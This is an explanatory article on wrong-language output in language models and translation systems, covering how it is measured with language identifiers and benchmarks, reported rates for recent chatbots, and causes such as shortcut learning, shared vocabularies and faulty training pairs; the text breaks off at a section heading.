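# Wrong-language output in language models: when fine-tuning fails to override earlier training

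## What is wrong-language output, and what is a prior?

Wrong-language output is text from a language model or translation system that is partly or wholly in a language neither the request nor its context called for. *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical case. The paper's translation system received the French sentence "Mettez-le sur quatre assiettes" with a tag for German. It produced the English "Put it on four plates" instead of the correct "Legen Sie ihn auf vier Teller".

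The system was asked to translate French into German and produced a good English translation instead. It could write German, because its training data paired many English sentences with German ones, but the data never paired French with German. Translation researchers call such a pair a zero-shot direction, and most of the early work on wrong-language output concerns these pairs.

Wrong-language output bears on a broader worry that later training only hides what an AI model learned earlier, and that the old behaviour returns on unfamiliar inputs. Language is convenient for testing this. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, point out that content errors, such as invented facts, are often subtle and hard to evaluate, while a reply in the wrong language is an obvious failure. A program can usually detect it with little compute.

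### How a model picks the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "So long and thanks for". The model first computes a score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If the only candidates were "all", "the", "your" and "that", with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, their probabilities would be 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

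There are several ways to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so an unlikely token still comes up now and then. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how often. It divides every logit u before the softmax:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

At τ = 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it rises to 0.95. At τ = 10, the four candidates have almost equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Translation systems mostly use beam search instead of sampling. The software extends several partial translations at once and outputs the one with the best overall score.

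Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so one token in the wrong language can switch the rest of the sentence to that language. *Toward Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with Universal Encoder and Decoder* (Ha, Niehues and Waibel, 2016) reported that in one of the earliest multilingual systems, when the first word was in the wrong language, the following words tended to be too. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Yang, Lee and Tadepalli, 2024) found the same pattern in its model's step-by-step probabilities, which were low for the first wrong-language token but high for the later ones. The position of that first token is now called the confusion point, a term that *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) uses for chatbots.

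### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the prior

Developers train a chatbot in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, using the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The training software adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty.

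The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text and not much else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, some stray text in the style of a web page and a note on which weekday 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

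Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any further training after pretraining. It comes in a few forms:

- Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same penalty but switches to a curated collection of instructions with correct responses.
- Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which (usually in the judgment of a person) is better. Training makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.
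- Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own responses, scores them, and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from a second model that developers have trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check, for instance of a maths answer.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on responses to imitate. It makes a reply in the wrong language less likely only by making one in the right language more likely, since the probabilities must sum to 1. Preference tuning can penalise the wrong language directly if the rejected replies include examples of it.

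The pretraining prior is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to possible outputs after pretraining and before any fine-tuning. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means what someone believes before seeing new evidence. Anyone with access to the base model can measure these probabilities for a given input.

### What "overriding" the prior would mean

Suppose a user writes "Wie koche ich Reis?" (how do I cook rice?). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model's reply can begin only with "Zuerst" (German) or "First" (English). The fine-tuning data contained short questions answered in the language of the question, but nothing like the same question at the end of ten pages of pasted notes. The numbers in this example are invented.

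| | Short question: "Zuerst" | Short question: "First" | After ten pages of notes: "Zuerst" | After ten pages of notes: "First" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning (the prior) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| After: English removed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| After: English unlikely everywhere | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| After: English unlikely only on familiar inputs | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

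Training never completely removes the possibility of English output, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Reducing that probability to exactly zero requires a filter outside the model that blocks English words.

Making English unlikely everywhere is a more realistic goal, but how often English still appears depends on the temperature, τ. If the probability of an English answer to the short question is 0.02 at τ = 1, the model answers in English once in 50 tries. The same model does so about once in 2,400 tries at τ = 0.5 and once in eight at τ = 2.

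In the bottom row, fine-tuning has worked only on inputs like those in the fine-tuning data. A tester who tries only short questions can't tell this model from the one in the row above, because the numbers are the same. The difference shows only under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives later differ from those it was trained on. A good score on familiar prompts is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has overridden a prior. For the general worry about training, "overriding" has to mean that the right language stays much more likely than the wrong one on unfamiliar inputs too.

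Something like the bottom row occurs in real systems. Wang and colleagues took correct German translations and computed, word by word, how much of the next-token probability their system placed on German. For English-to-German translation, which the system had trained on, nearly all of it went to German. For French-to-German, about 39% went to other languages. This system learned only from sentence pairs and had no pretraining stage, so the 39% is not a pretraining prior. But the result shows that a model can learn to write German in one situation without that learning carrying over to a similar one.

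### What counts as the fault

*Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of language models for mixed-language text, describes code-switching, or mixing languages, as ubiquitous in multilingual communities. Marchisio and colleagues chose the word "confusion" partly to distinguish the error from this ordinary practice. Their example of the practice is a Japanese writer using the English acronym "AI" in a Japanese sentence. If an automatic detector flagged the acronym as wrong-language output, that would be a false positive.

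Wrong-language output is not always easy to identify. If a user's message is half Hindi and half English, the right language for the reply may not be obvious. *OLA* (2026) studies these cases, where a model has to infer the language from context because no one has stated it. Most other studies avoid this difficulty by testing prompts that are in one language or that specify the reply language.

Wrong-language output is also different from poor translation, such as a clumsy sentence in the requested German. "Put it on four plates" is a good translation, although it is in the wrong language. To check how good such outputs are, Yang and colleagues collected 172 French sentences that their system had translated into English despite a German tag, then asked it for English translations of the same sentences. The two sets of translations were very similar. Compared with human English translations,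 the accidental ones scored 26.9 and the requested ones 34.9 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100. The accidental translations were somewhat worse but kept most of the meaning.

The two faults can also occur together. In an example from *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2020), a French sentence, again tagged for German, produced output beginning "Les Member States have been consultedés". Ordinary quality scores do not separate the two faults, since even fluent English scores close to zero against a German reference. *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (2019) therefore scored its system again on only the sentences that came out in the right language.

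### The names

Researchers have reported this fault several times and given it different names. In 2016, Ha and colleagues reported, without naming the fault, that 9.7% of sentences came out in the wrong language when they translated from German to French without any German–French training pairs. Ha, Niehues and Waibel (2017) called it the "language bias problem" in *Effective Strategies in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* and blamed unbalanced training data. Zhang and colleagues introduced the name translation researchers still use, "off-target translation", in April 2020.

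Researchers who fine-tuned multilingual models on a single task ran into wrong-language output separately and gave it different names. *mT5* (October 2020) used "accidental translation" for a model that answered "six years" where the Spanish passage said "seis años". In *mmT5*, Pfeiffer, Piccinno and colleagues (2023) used "source language hallucination" for text with the correct meaning in the wrong language. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks*, list both terms alongside "catastrophic forgetting", which other researchers had used in 2022. Marchisio and colleagues introduced "language confusion" in 2024 for chatbots, where the wrong language may appear in a word, a line or the whole response.

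Some of these names imply a cause. "Forgetting" implies that the model has lost its ability to write the right language, and "bias" implies that something in the data made it favor another. "Off-target" and "confusion" mostly describe what happened, so they are safer to use while the cause is in dispute.

### Three possible causes

One explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model to answer in the user's language only on inputs like the fine-tuning data, and the pretraining prior takes over elsewhere. If so, the base model should lean toward the wrong language on the same input, and the fault should get worse as inputs become less familiar. Marchisio and colleagues found that base models are among the more prone to language confusion, which fits this explanation. Lambert argues that fine-tuning mostly draws out and amplifies abilities already present in the base model, which fits too.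 If fine-tuning works that way, unwanted tendencies could plausibly survive it as well.

Alternatively, the bias may come from fine-tuning itself. A model might learn to write a hundred languages in pretraining, then see only English answers during fine-tuning. *mT5* suggests that non-English tokens grow steadily less likely in that situation, until the model is most likely to answer any question in English. If this explanation is right, the base model should produce the wrong language less often than the fine-tuned one, and the wrong language should be that of the fine-tuning data. The details of the fine-tuning should also matter a good deal, and Chirkova and Nikoulina found that wrong-language output depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made at each step.

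The remaining candidate explanation is that the training data contained faulty examples. Wang and colleagues ran a language detector over a widely used collection of translation pairs and found that 5.8% of the translations were in the wrong language, usually the source language. The share was 9.0% for English–French pairs and 1.1% for English–Japanese. A system trained on such pairs learns that copying the input is sometimes correct. This explanation best fits outputs that repeat the source, which are common. In the French-to-German test of Yang and colleagues, 29.4% of outputs were in French and 10.5% in English.

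These explanations are hard to distinguish by output alone, mainly because English dominates both the pretraining and the fine-tuning of many chatbots, so either could cause an unwanted English reply. *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) reports that 77% of its wrong-language translations were in English, the language at the centre of its training data. More informative experiments compare a base model with its fine-tuned version on the same prompts, change the language of the fine-tuning data while keeping the pretraining the same, or retrain without the faulty examples.

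## How is it measured, and how common is it?

Researchers check which language a model has answered in with language identifiers, programs that take a piece of text and output its most likely language. Checking by hand would require fluent readers of every language, who would have to repeat the work for every new model. Identifiers also make mistakes, and these matter more as models improve.

### Language identifiers and their errors

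Researchers usually identify the language of an output with fastText, a small text classifier. It splits the text into words and short letter sequences, converts each into a list of numbers, averages the lists and computes a probability for each language it covers. Sequences like "sch" and "ung" make German more likely. *CC-Tuning* (2025) used a version that covers 176 languages. An older tool, langdetect, also uses letter sequences and covers 55 languages. Its method is partly random, so it can give different answers for the same short text.

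The language of a short string is hard to identify because the string contains little evidence. "Hand", for example, is a word in English, German and Dutch. For this reason, Marchisio and colleagues apply fastText only to lines of more than four words, so their line check skips a three-word English heading in an Arabic answer.

Closely related languages are hard to tell apart in text of any length. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the newer identifiers OpenLID and GlotLID often struggle to do this, and to tell real text from noise. The paper covers Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, the Scandinavian languages, and the Romance varieties of northern Italy and southern France. Combining several identifiers made the labels more precise but left much less text labelled in languages with little data.

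For such languages, it can be hard to tell whether the model or the identifier is wrong. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) collected text in Hausa and in Fongbe, a language of Benin, from Gemini and GPT-4o Mini. GlotLID recognised 89% of Gemini's Hausa texts and all of GPT-4o Mini's, but only 63% of Gemini's Fongbe texts and 53% of GPT-4o Mini's. It mostly labelled the rest English, Yoruba or French. Some of those texts probably did contain English or French, but others may have been in a relative of Fongbe that GlotLID misidentified.

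Some foreign material also belongs in the text, such as code, or the acronym "AI" in a Japanese sentence. Marchisio and colleagues dealt with this mostly by removing prompts that called for code, equations, lists or one-word answers, as well as questions about things like American national parks, whose names the detector would flag as the wrong language.

A cruder method is to look only at the script. A program can tell Arabic letters from Latin ones with near certainty, even within a single word, but it can't tell Spanish from English this way.

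### The off-target rate

For translation systems, the standard measure is the off-target rate:

off-target rate = (translations whose detected language is not the requested one) / (all translations)

In the French-to-German test described earlier, it was at least 39.9%.

The identifier's errors enter the result directly. If r is the true rate, s the share of wrong-language translations that the identifier catches and f the share of correct ones that it flags by mistake, then

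measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose the identifier catches every translation in the wrong language but also flags 2% of those in the right one. If a system's true error rate is 40%, the measured rate is 41.2%. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is about 3%, and most of the flagged translations are in the right language. These false flags hardly mattered for the early zero-shot systems, which had high error rates, but for a strong chatbot they can outnumber the real errors.

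### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio and colleagues at Cohere, which sells chatbots, built the most widely used test of wrong-language output in chatbots. It covers 15 languages in two settings. The monolingual setting has 2,600 prompts that should be answered in the language they are written in. The cross-lingual setting has 4,500 English prompts that ask for a reply in one of the other 14 languages, for instance with "Respond in French" at the start or "Generate an essay in Korean" as part of the request. The prompts come from existing public collections, including conversations people had with ChatGPT, and from annotators whom Cohere paid to write new ones. Replies are limited to 100 tokens.

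The scoring program splits each response into lines and runs fastText on every line that is long enough. It then looks for stray words in the responses that passed. For Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese, it searches for English dictionary words that don't normally occur in such text. For languages in the Latin alphabet, it searches for characters from other scripts. The word check therefore misses an English word in a German sentence or a Chinese word in a Korean one.

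There are three scores:

- Line-level pass rate (LPR) = responses with no wrong-language line / all responses
- Word-level pass rate (WPR) = responses with no wrong-language line or word / responses with no wrong-language line
- Language confusion pass rate (LCPR) = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

The last is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it stays close to the lower one. The paper explains the choice with an imaginary model that answers 100 Arabic prompts, once entirely in Arabic and 99 times entirely in English. Its LPR is 1%. The word check applies only to the one response that passed, which contains no English, so the WPR is 100%. An ordinary average would be 50.5%, which is misleadingly high for a model that almost never answers in Arabic. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.01 × 1 / 1.01, or about 2%.

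The line-level pass rate is easy to misread because it is the percentage of responses with every line in the right language, not the percentage of lines. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, describe it as the percentage of lines in the right language, and cite GPT-4o's 88% on cross-lingual Portuguese as evidence that many of its lines were wrong. But that figure means fastText flagged at least one line in 12% of responses, so the share of wrong lines could be much smaller. For Llama 3 70B Instruct in the cross-lingual setting, for example, 30.3% of responses passed, but 53.4% of lines were in the right language.

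### Why length matters

Any response with a single flagged line fails, so longer responses have more chances to fail. If each token has a probability p of being in the wrong language, the probability that a response of n tokens contains at least one such token is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of a wrong-language error is 1 in 10,000 at each token, the chance of at least one error is about 1% in 100 tokens, the benchmark's limit. It rises to 9.5% in 1,000 tokens, a fairly ordinary length for a chatbot answer, and to 63% in 10,000. A model that scores nearly perfectly on the benchmark could therefore, in principle, make such an error in about one in ten 1,000-token answers.

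The formula assumes that the tokens are independent and equally risky. A wrong-language token actually makes further ones more likely, but this doesn't affect the failure rate because the response has already failed by then. Differences in risk between prompts matter much more. If 1% of prompts make a model answer in English from the first word and the other 99% never produce wrong-language output, the failure rate is 1% at any response length.

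Real models are probably somewhere in between. Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 responses of 100 tokens each that Cohere's model Command R wrote to Chinese prompts, and found nine switches into English. If the switches had been spread at random over the 1,500 tokens, they would have affected about seven responses, but they affected five. The switches may therefore cluster somewhat, though 15 responses are far too few to be sure.

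The same effect distorts comparisons between models. A model that stops after 30 tokens has fewer chances to slip into the wrong language than one that uses all 100. The limit also allows some models more text than others, because some split the same Hindi sentence into many more tokens.

### Scores in 2024

The first results varied widely. In the monolingual setting, the line-level pass rate was 98.9% for GPT-4o and 99.2% for Cohere's Command R+. Mistral Large scored 69.9%, and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 46.0% overall and 0% in Korean. Meta's next version, Llama 3.1, reached 99.0%.

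The cross-lingual setting was harder for nearly all the models. An updated Command R+ scored highest, at 95.4%. GPT-4o scored 92.4%, Llama 3.1 scored 81.4% and Llama 3 scored 30.3%. Long, complex prompts made up a third of the set and accounted for much of the shortfall among the stronger models.

### How common it is now

Wrong-language output is rare when someone writes to a strong chatbot in a major language and expects an answer in that language. By 2024, the best models were counted as failing in about one response in 100, and fastText probably misidentified the language in some of those. Wrong-language output is much more common in small models, when the expected answer is in a different language from the prompt, and when the input mixes languages.

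Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) gives newer cross-lingual scores for nine models on the same benchmark. For seven of them, the table gives the percentage of responses in which every line was in the requested language.

| Model | Average, 14 languages | Spanish | Arabic | Korean | Chinese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (updated) | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 90.6 | 89.0 |
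| Command A | 93.0 | 94.8 | 98.2 | 93.4 | 90.3 | 84.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.8 | 93.2 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 86.2 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 91.3 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 78.9 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.6 | 94.2 | 94.9 | 91.5 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 88.9 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 87.4 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 75.9 | 83.4 | 85.3 | 76.1 | 77.2 | 65.0 |

Most of these models failed in between one in 20 and one in nine responses. Small differences between papers mean little, though. GPT-4o scored 92.4% in 2024 and 88.9% here, perhaps because the model version or the settings had changed.

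The Indonesian scores look suspiciously low. Indonesian ranks lowest or second-lowest for eight of the report's nine models, although it has far more speakers and more text online than many languages with higher scores. It also ranked lowest for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 in the 2024 monolingual test, where most other languages scored close to 100%. Indonesian and Malay are very similar, so fastText is probably labeling some correct Indonesian responses as Malay. If so, a substantial share of the recorded failures were actually in the right language.

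Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, avoided the benchmark altogether. They found that its detector was sometimes wrong and that some of its prompts called for mixed languages. Their test uses single English sentences for translation into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They kept only sentences whose human translation contains no Latin letters, and counted the outputs with at least one character from the wrong script. They tested 14 commercial chat models, including these six:

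| Model | Outputs with Chinese or Japanese characters (%) | Outputs with Latin letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Grok-4 | 0.18 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27 | 5.07 |

The team, which works on Qwen at Alibaba, reported the worst result for its own model. Smaller models often did even worse. Qwen3-8B put Latin letters into 12.1% of its translations and Llama 3.1 8B into 8.4%, although the figure for Gemma 3 12B was only 1.0%.

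The figures for Latin letters are probably a little too high. If the human translator spelled a company's name in Arabic letters and the model left it in Latin ones, the test counts an error where many readers would see none. Chinese characters in a Hebrew sentence can't be explained this way. But these rates are per sentence, so the chance of a slip is higher for a whole document. If 0.5% of sentences contain a slip and the slips are independent, a document of 40 sentences has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

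All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better or worse. DeepSeek's v3.1, for example, put Latin letters into about twice as many translations as its predecessor from March 2025, which did so in 0.57% of them.

Rates can be far higher when the prompt mixes languages. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 500 English trivia questions, each preceded by a Hindi sentence saying that it was irrelevant and should be ignored. Llama 3.1 8B used Hindi script in 58% of its answers. None of the other four did so in more than 1.2%, but three of them became much more likely to say that they did not know. Because the models differed so much, an average over all five would be misleading. Similar mixing can occur in practice, since systems that search for text and paste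 it into the prompt commonly draw on documents in several languages.

### What the scores leave out

These rates don't measure whether the answers are good. A model that replies to every Arabic prompt with the same irrelevant Arabic sentence has a perfect pass rate. A correct answer can also be in the wrong language or script. In the trivia test, Llama 3.1 8B switched to Hindi script on 148 questions that it had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence. Marwah and colleagues read these answers and found that 120 were still correct, such as "Colombia" spelled in Hindi letters. Software that compared the answers with an English key marked most of the switched ones wrong, so the model appeared to invent answers 71% of the time. Correcting these errors lowered the rate to 47%, compared with 42% without the Hindi sentence.

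The pass rates also don't measure severity. They count one stray English line in a long Korean answer the same as an answer entirely in English, though a Korean reader could still use the first. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) measures the share of wrong-language tokens and lines in each response and averages it over all responses, so an isolated slip counts for less. But a model with occasional total failures can get the same average as one with frequent small slips.

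The benchmark can miss differences between dialects entirely, because fastText has a single label for Arabic. The *Command A* report also scores how well models keep to Egyptian, Saudi, Syrian or Moroccan Arabic when the prompt calls for it. The updated Command R+ has the best average pass rate of the nine models but the lowest dialect scores, 1.9 with prompts in the dialect and 6.1 with English prompts. Command A scores 24.2 and 33.5. The benchmark counts a formal Arabic reply to a Moroccan Arabic prompt as correct, though the person who wrote the prompt may well feel that the model has answered in the wrong language.

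The benchmark also has no figures for multi-turn conversations or prompts that mix languages. The length formula is a poor substitute in long conversations, because an early reply in the wrong language stays in the context and can influence later ones. All the cross-lingual prompts are in English. Sterz and colleagues found that models have particular trouble when, for example, a French prompt asks for an answer in German, so the English-only scores probably overstate how well models handle cross-lingual requests.

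The desired language is sometimes a matter of judgment. *TLPO* (2026) ran its tests on Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese twice, first treating English words as neutral and then counting all English as an error. Both methods are defensible, and they give different rates for the same outputs. Judgment is also needed for the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the models it started from never reasoned in Greek when the question was in Greek. That is a failure on every question for a student who wants to follow the steps, but a user who reads only the final answer might never notice.

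## Why do translation models fall back into English?

Translation models fall back into English mainly because, in most large training collections, every sentence in another language comes with an English translation. A model can therefore do well in training by writing English whenever the input isn't English, without using the instruction that specifies the target language. The problem appears when someone asks for a translation between two languages that the data didn't pair.

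### One model and its tags

A typical translation model has two parts. The encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), one for each token. The decoder writes the translation token by token, using those vectors and the tokens it has already written. Early multilingual systems needed a separate encoder or decoder for each language. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) instead used a single model for all language pairs. Its only change to the data was an artificial token at the start of each source sentence that indicates the target language. Researchers call this token a language tag.

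With 100 languages there are 9,900 translation directions, counting German to French and French to German separately, and most of them have little translated text. Zhang, Williams and colleagues built OPUS-100, a training collection that many later papers use. It contains 55 million sentence pairs, all with English on one side, so it covers 198 directions and leaves the other 9,702 as zero-shot. English is the target in half of the training examples, and the other 99 languages share the remaining half, averaging about 0.5% of the examples each.

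The usual way to handle a language pair the model hasn't trained on is pivoting, which means translating into English first and then from English into the target language. The model has trained on both of these steps, so it produces the wrong language much less often. But pivoting takes about twice as long, and any errors in the first step carry over into the second.

Most of the models in this section, like the French-to-German system described earlier, were trained only on translation pairs, without pretraining. Their "prior" is the mix of languages in that data. They can show how a model learns to ignore an instruction, but not whether fine-tuning fails to remove earlier habits.

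### A shortcut that fits the training data

Suppose a model trains on English paired with German and English paired with French. Two different rules fit everything it sees:

| Input | Tag | Output if the model follows the tag | Output if it follows the tag only for English input, and otherwise writes English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | English | English | English |
| French | English | English | English |
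| English | German | German | German |
| English | French | French | French |
| German | French (not in training) | French | English |

The two rules give the same outputs on the first four rows, so the training penalty doesn't favour either. They differ only on the zero-shot direction.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, argued that models learn something close to the second rule. They measured it with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the source language i and the output language z, it is

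I(i; z) = Σ p(i, z) log₂ [p(i, z) / (p(i) p(z))], where the sum runs over all combinations of i and z.

In a hypothetical test set, half the sentences are English and half are German, and each has a French or a Spanish tag with equal probability. If the model follows the tags, the output language is independent of the input language, and the mutual information between them is 0 bits. If the model uses the shortcut, it translates every German sentence into English and every English sentence into French or Spanish. The output language then identifies the input language, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

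Gu and colleagues trained models on European Parliament proceedings in English, German, Spanish and French, using several training settings. Translation quality in the trained directions was the same under nearly all the settings, but zero-shot quality varied widely, and one setting failed completely. In a run with larger batches, zero-shot quality fell as the mutual information rose. Trained directions often kept improving while zero-shot ones got worse. In a separate model trained on United Nations documents, they tracked how the model translated one Russian sentence tagged for Chinese output at four stages of training. The output was in Chinese at first, then included some English words, and was entirely in English by the end, so in this example at least, the model stopped following the tag as training went on.

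The mutual information is weak evidence about the cause, though. Gu and colleagues computed it from the detected language of the outputs, so it rises almost automatically when more outputs are in English.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a model on only German to English and English to French, so the source language alone determined the output language and the tag was redundant. The model scored 6.0 BLEU on German to French, compared with 31.7 for pivoting through English with the same two directions. When they added the task of restoring English sentences with 30% of the tokens missing, the German-to-French score rose to 31.1.

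The added task contains no German or French, so it can't have taught the model anything about either language. But it meant that an English input could now lead to English or French output, depending on the tag. This is probably the best evidence that the shortcut causes the fault. The task also worked on a larger model that covered Arabic, Chinese and Russian, each paired with English, where it raised the share of zero-shot translations in the right language from 57.5% to 95.8%, with no loss on the trained directions.

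### Losing the tag in the encoder

In *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues looked for where in the model the tag loses its effect. They paired English with ten other languages and tested all 90 directions between those ten. On average, 29% of translations were in the wrong language, and for Turkish to Gujarati, 95% were. Of the wrong-language translations, 77% were in English and another 15% were copies of the input.

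Scarce training data explains some of the wrong-language output. Gujarati had the least training data, and 77% of translations into it were in the wrong language. But the rate was 27% for translations between the four languages with the most data (Czech, French, German and Finnish), higher than the 21% to 23% for translations between one of them and a low-resource language.

Chen and colleagues then ran the same French sentences through the encoder with different tags, averaged the vectors for each sentence and plotted the results in two dimensions. Sentences with Turkish and Romanian tags formed separate clusters, but most of the others overlapped with the sentences tagged for English. The researchers conclude that the encoder mostly failed to pass on the tag, so the decoder received nearly the same input for a German request as for an English one. It then produced English, the language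 it had written most often in training. This evidence is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that the decoder could still use. It does fit the error rates, as Romanian and Turkish had the fewest wrong-language translations of all the target languages.

The next question was why some tags survive better than others. Chen and colleagues suspected shared tokens. Multilingual models usually have one vocabulary for all languages, so the same token "de" can appear in French, Spanish and Romanian. When the decoder learns to write "de", that example does little to connect the French tag with French. To measure the similarity of two languages A and B, they compared how often each token x occurs in them:

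D(A‖B) = Σ A(x) log [A(x) / B(x)]

Here A(x) is the share of the tokens in language A that are x. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Chen and colleagues retrained the model with equal amounts of data for each pair and compared this divergence with the off-target rate. The average correlation was −0.77, so more similar vocabularies went with more wrong-language output. For translation from French, Czech and German, the correlation was between −0.75 and −0.92. But the researchers had to drop three languages for lack of data, which left six target languages for each source language, so each correlation rests on very few points.

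### What happens with separate vocabularies

The vocabulary experiments are more informative because they change the suspected cause. Separate vocabularies give each language its own copy of every token, so the French "de" and the Spanish "de" are different tokens.

| Vocabulary | Off-target rate | Zero-shot BLEU | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 29% | 10.2 | 308 million |
| Separate in the decoder only | 5% | 12.4 | 515 million |
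| Separate in the encoder and the decoder | 84% | 2.1 | 722 million |
| Shared, plus 10,000 language-specific tokens in the decoder | 8% | 12.1 | 308 million |

Separating the decoder's vocabulary by language nearly eliminated wrong-language output. Separating the encoder's vocabulary as well made the problem far worse than it was before either change. Distinguishing clearly between languages therefore helps on the output side but can do great harm on the input side.

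Chen and colleagues explain the 84% with the same shortcut that Gu and colleagues described. If every input token belongs to only one language, the first token identifies the source language. In English-centred data, the model can predict the output language almost entirely from the source language, so it learns to ignore the tag. On this account, a shared input vocabulary helps somewhat because it makes the shortcut harder to learn.

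That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Shared input tokens may also help the encoder represent French and German sentences similarly, which a model needs in order to apply what it learned from English–German pairs to a French sentence. Separating the input vocabulary would remove both benefits. Either way, the result rules out the idea that models produce the wrong language because they can't tell languages apart.

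The last row of the table shows the method that Chen and colleagues recommend. It finds the tokens that are frequent in two languages and splits only those into language-specific copies. The vocabulary stays the same size, training takes no extra compute, and quality on the trained directions doesn't fall. The method helped less on OPUS-100, where the off-target rate fell only from 72% to 58%.

By contrast, a broader study, *Towards a Better Understanding of Variations in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation Performance* (Tan and Monz, 2023), found that more vocabulary overlap went with better zero-shot translation. It tested 1,560 zero-shot directions between 40 languages. A model's quality on translation to and from English explained 61% of the variation between directions, and adding vocabulary overlap raised this to 80%. The two results are compatible because they measure different things: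 a model may translate French into Spanish better than into Finnish, and also be more likely to confuse French with Spanish.

Tan and Monz also argue that wrong-language output is more likely a symptom of poor zero-shot translation than its root cause. In translation directions where less than 5% of the output was in the wrong language, scores on a version of BLEU still ranged from 0.1 to 34.6. A translation can therefore be in the right language and still be poor, but this doesn't show that poor translation causes wrong-language output. The vocabulary experiments suggest that wrong-language output has causes of its own.

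### Faulty pairs and the limits of filtering

Wang, Jiao and colleagues found that 5.8% of the translations in a common collection were in the wrong language. When they retrained their models without those pairs, using a target-language tag in the encoder, the off-target rate fell from 32.1% to 10.0%. About half of the faulty pairs were exact copies of the source sentence. Removing only the copies lowered the rate to 12.3%, while removing only the other faulty pairs lowered it to 31.1%. With a different arrangement of tags, removing either kind helped about equally.

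Removing faulty pairs also reduced translations into a third language, mostly English, from 22.9% to 8.3%. The reason is less obvious, but a likely one is that half of the training examples go from English into another language. A faulty English-to-German example has a German tag but an English "translation", so it teaches the model that a German tag can go with English output.

Wang and colleagues also tried vocabulary masking, which sets the probability of every token outside the target language's vocabulary to zero when the model writes. On OPUS-100, removing the faulty pairs cut the off-target rate from 92.7% to 45.0%, masking alone cut it to 23.1%, and the two together cut it to 16.4%. Neither method reduced quality on the trained directions. But masking can't block an English word whose tokens also occur in German. When Chen and colleagues tried it on French to German with an ordinary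 shared vocabulary, the rate only fell from 38.3% to 36.4%.

Wang and colleagues also found that a wider beam search made zero-shot output worse. With more candidates, the search more often found an English translation that the model scored higher than the German one. For these inputs, then, the model often assigns English a higher probability than the language in the tag, so the English output isn't caused by too limited a search.

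### Moving the tag

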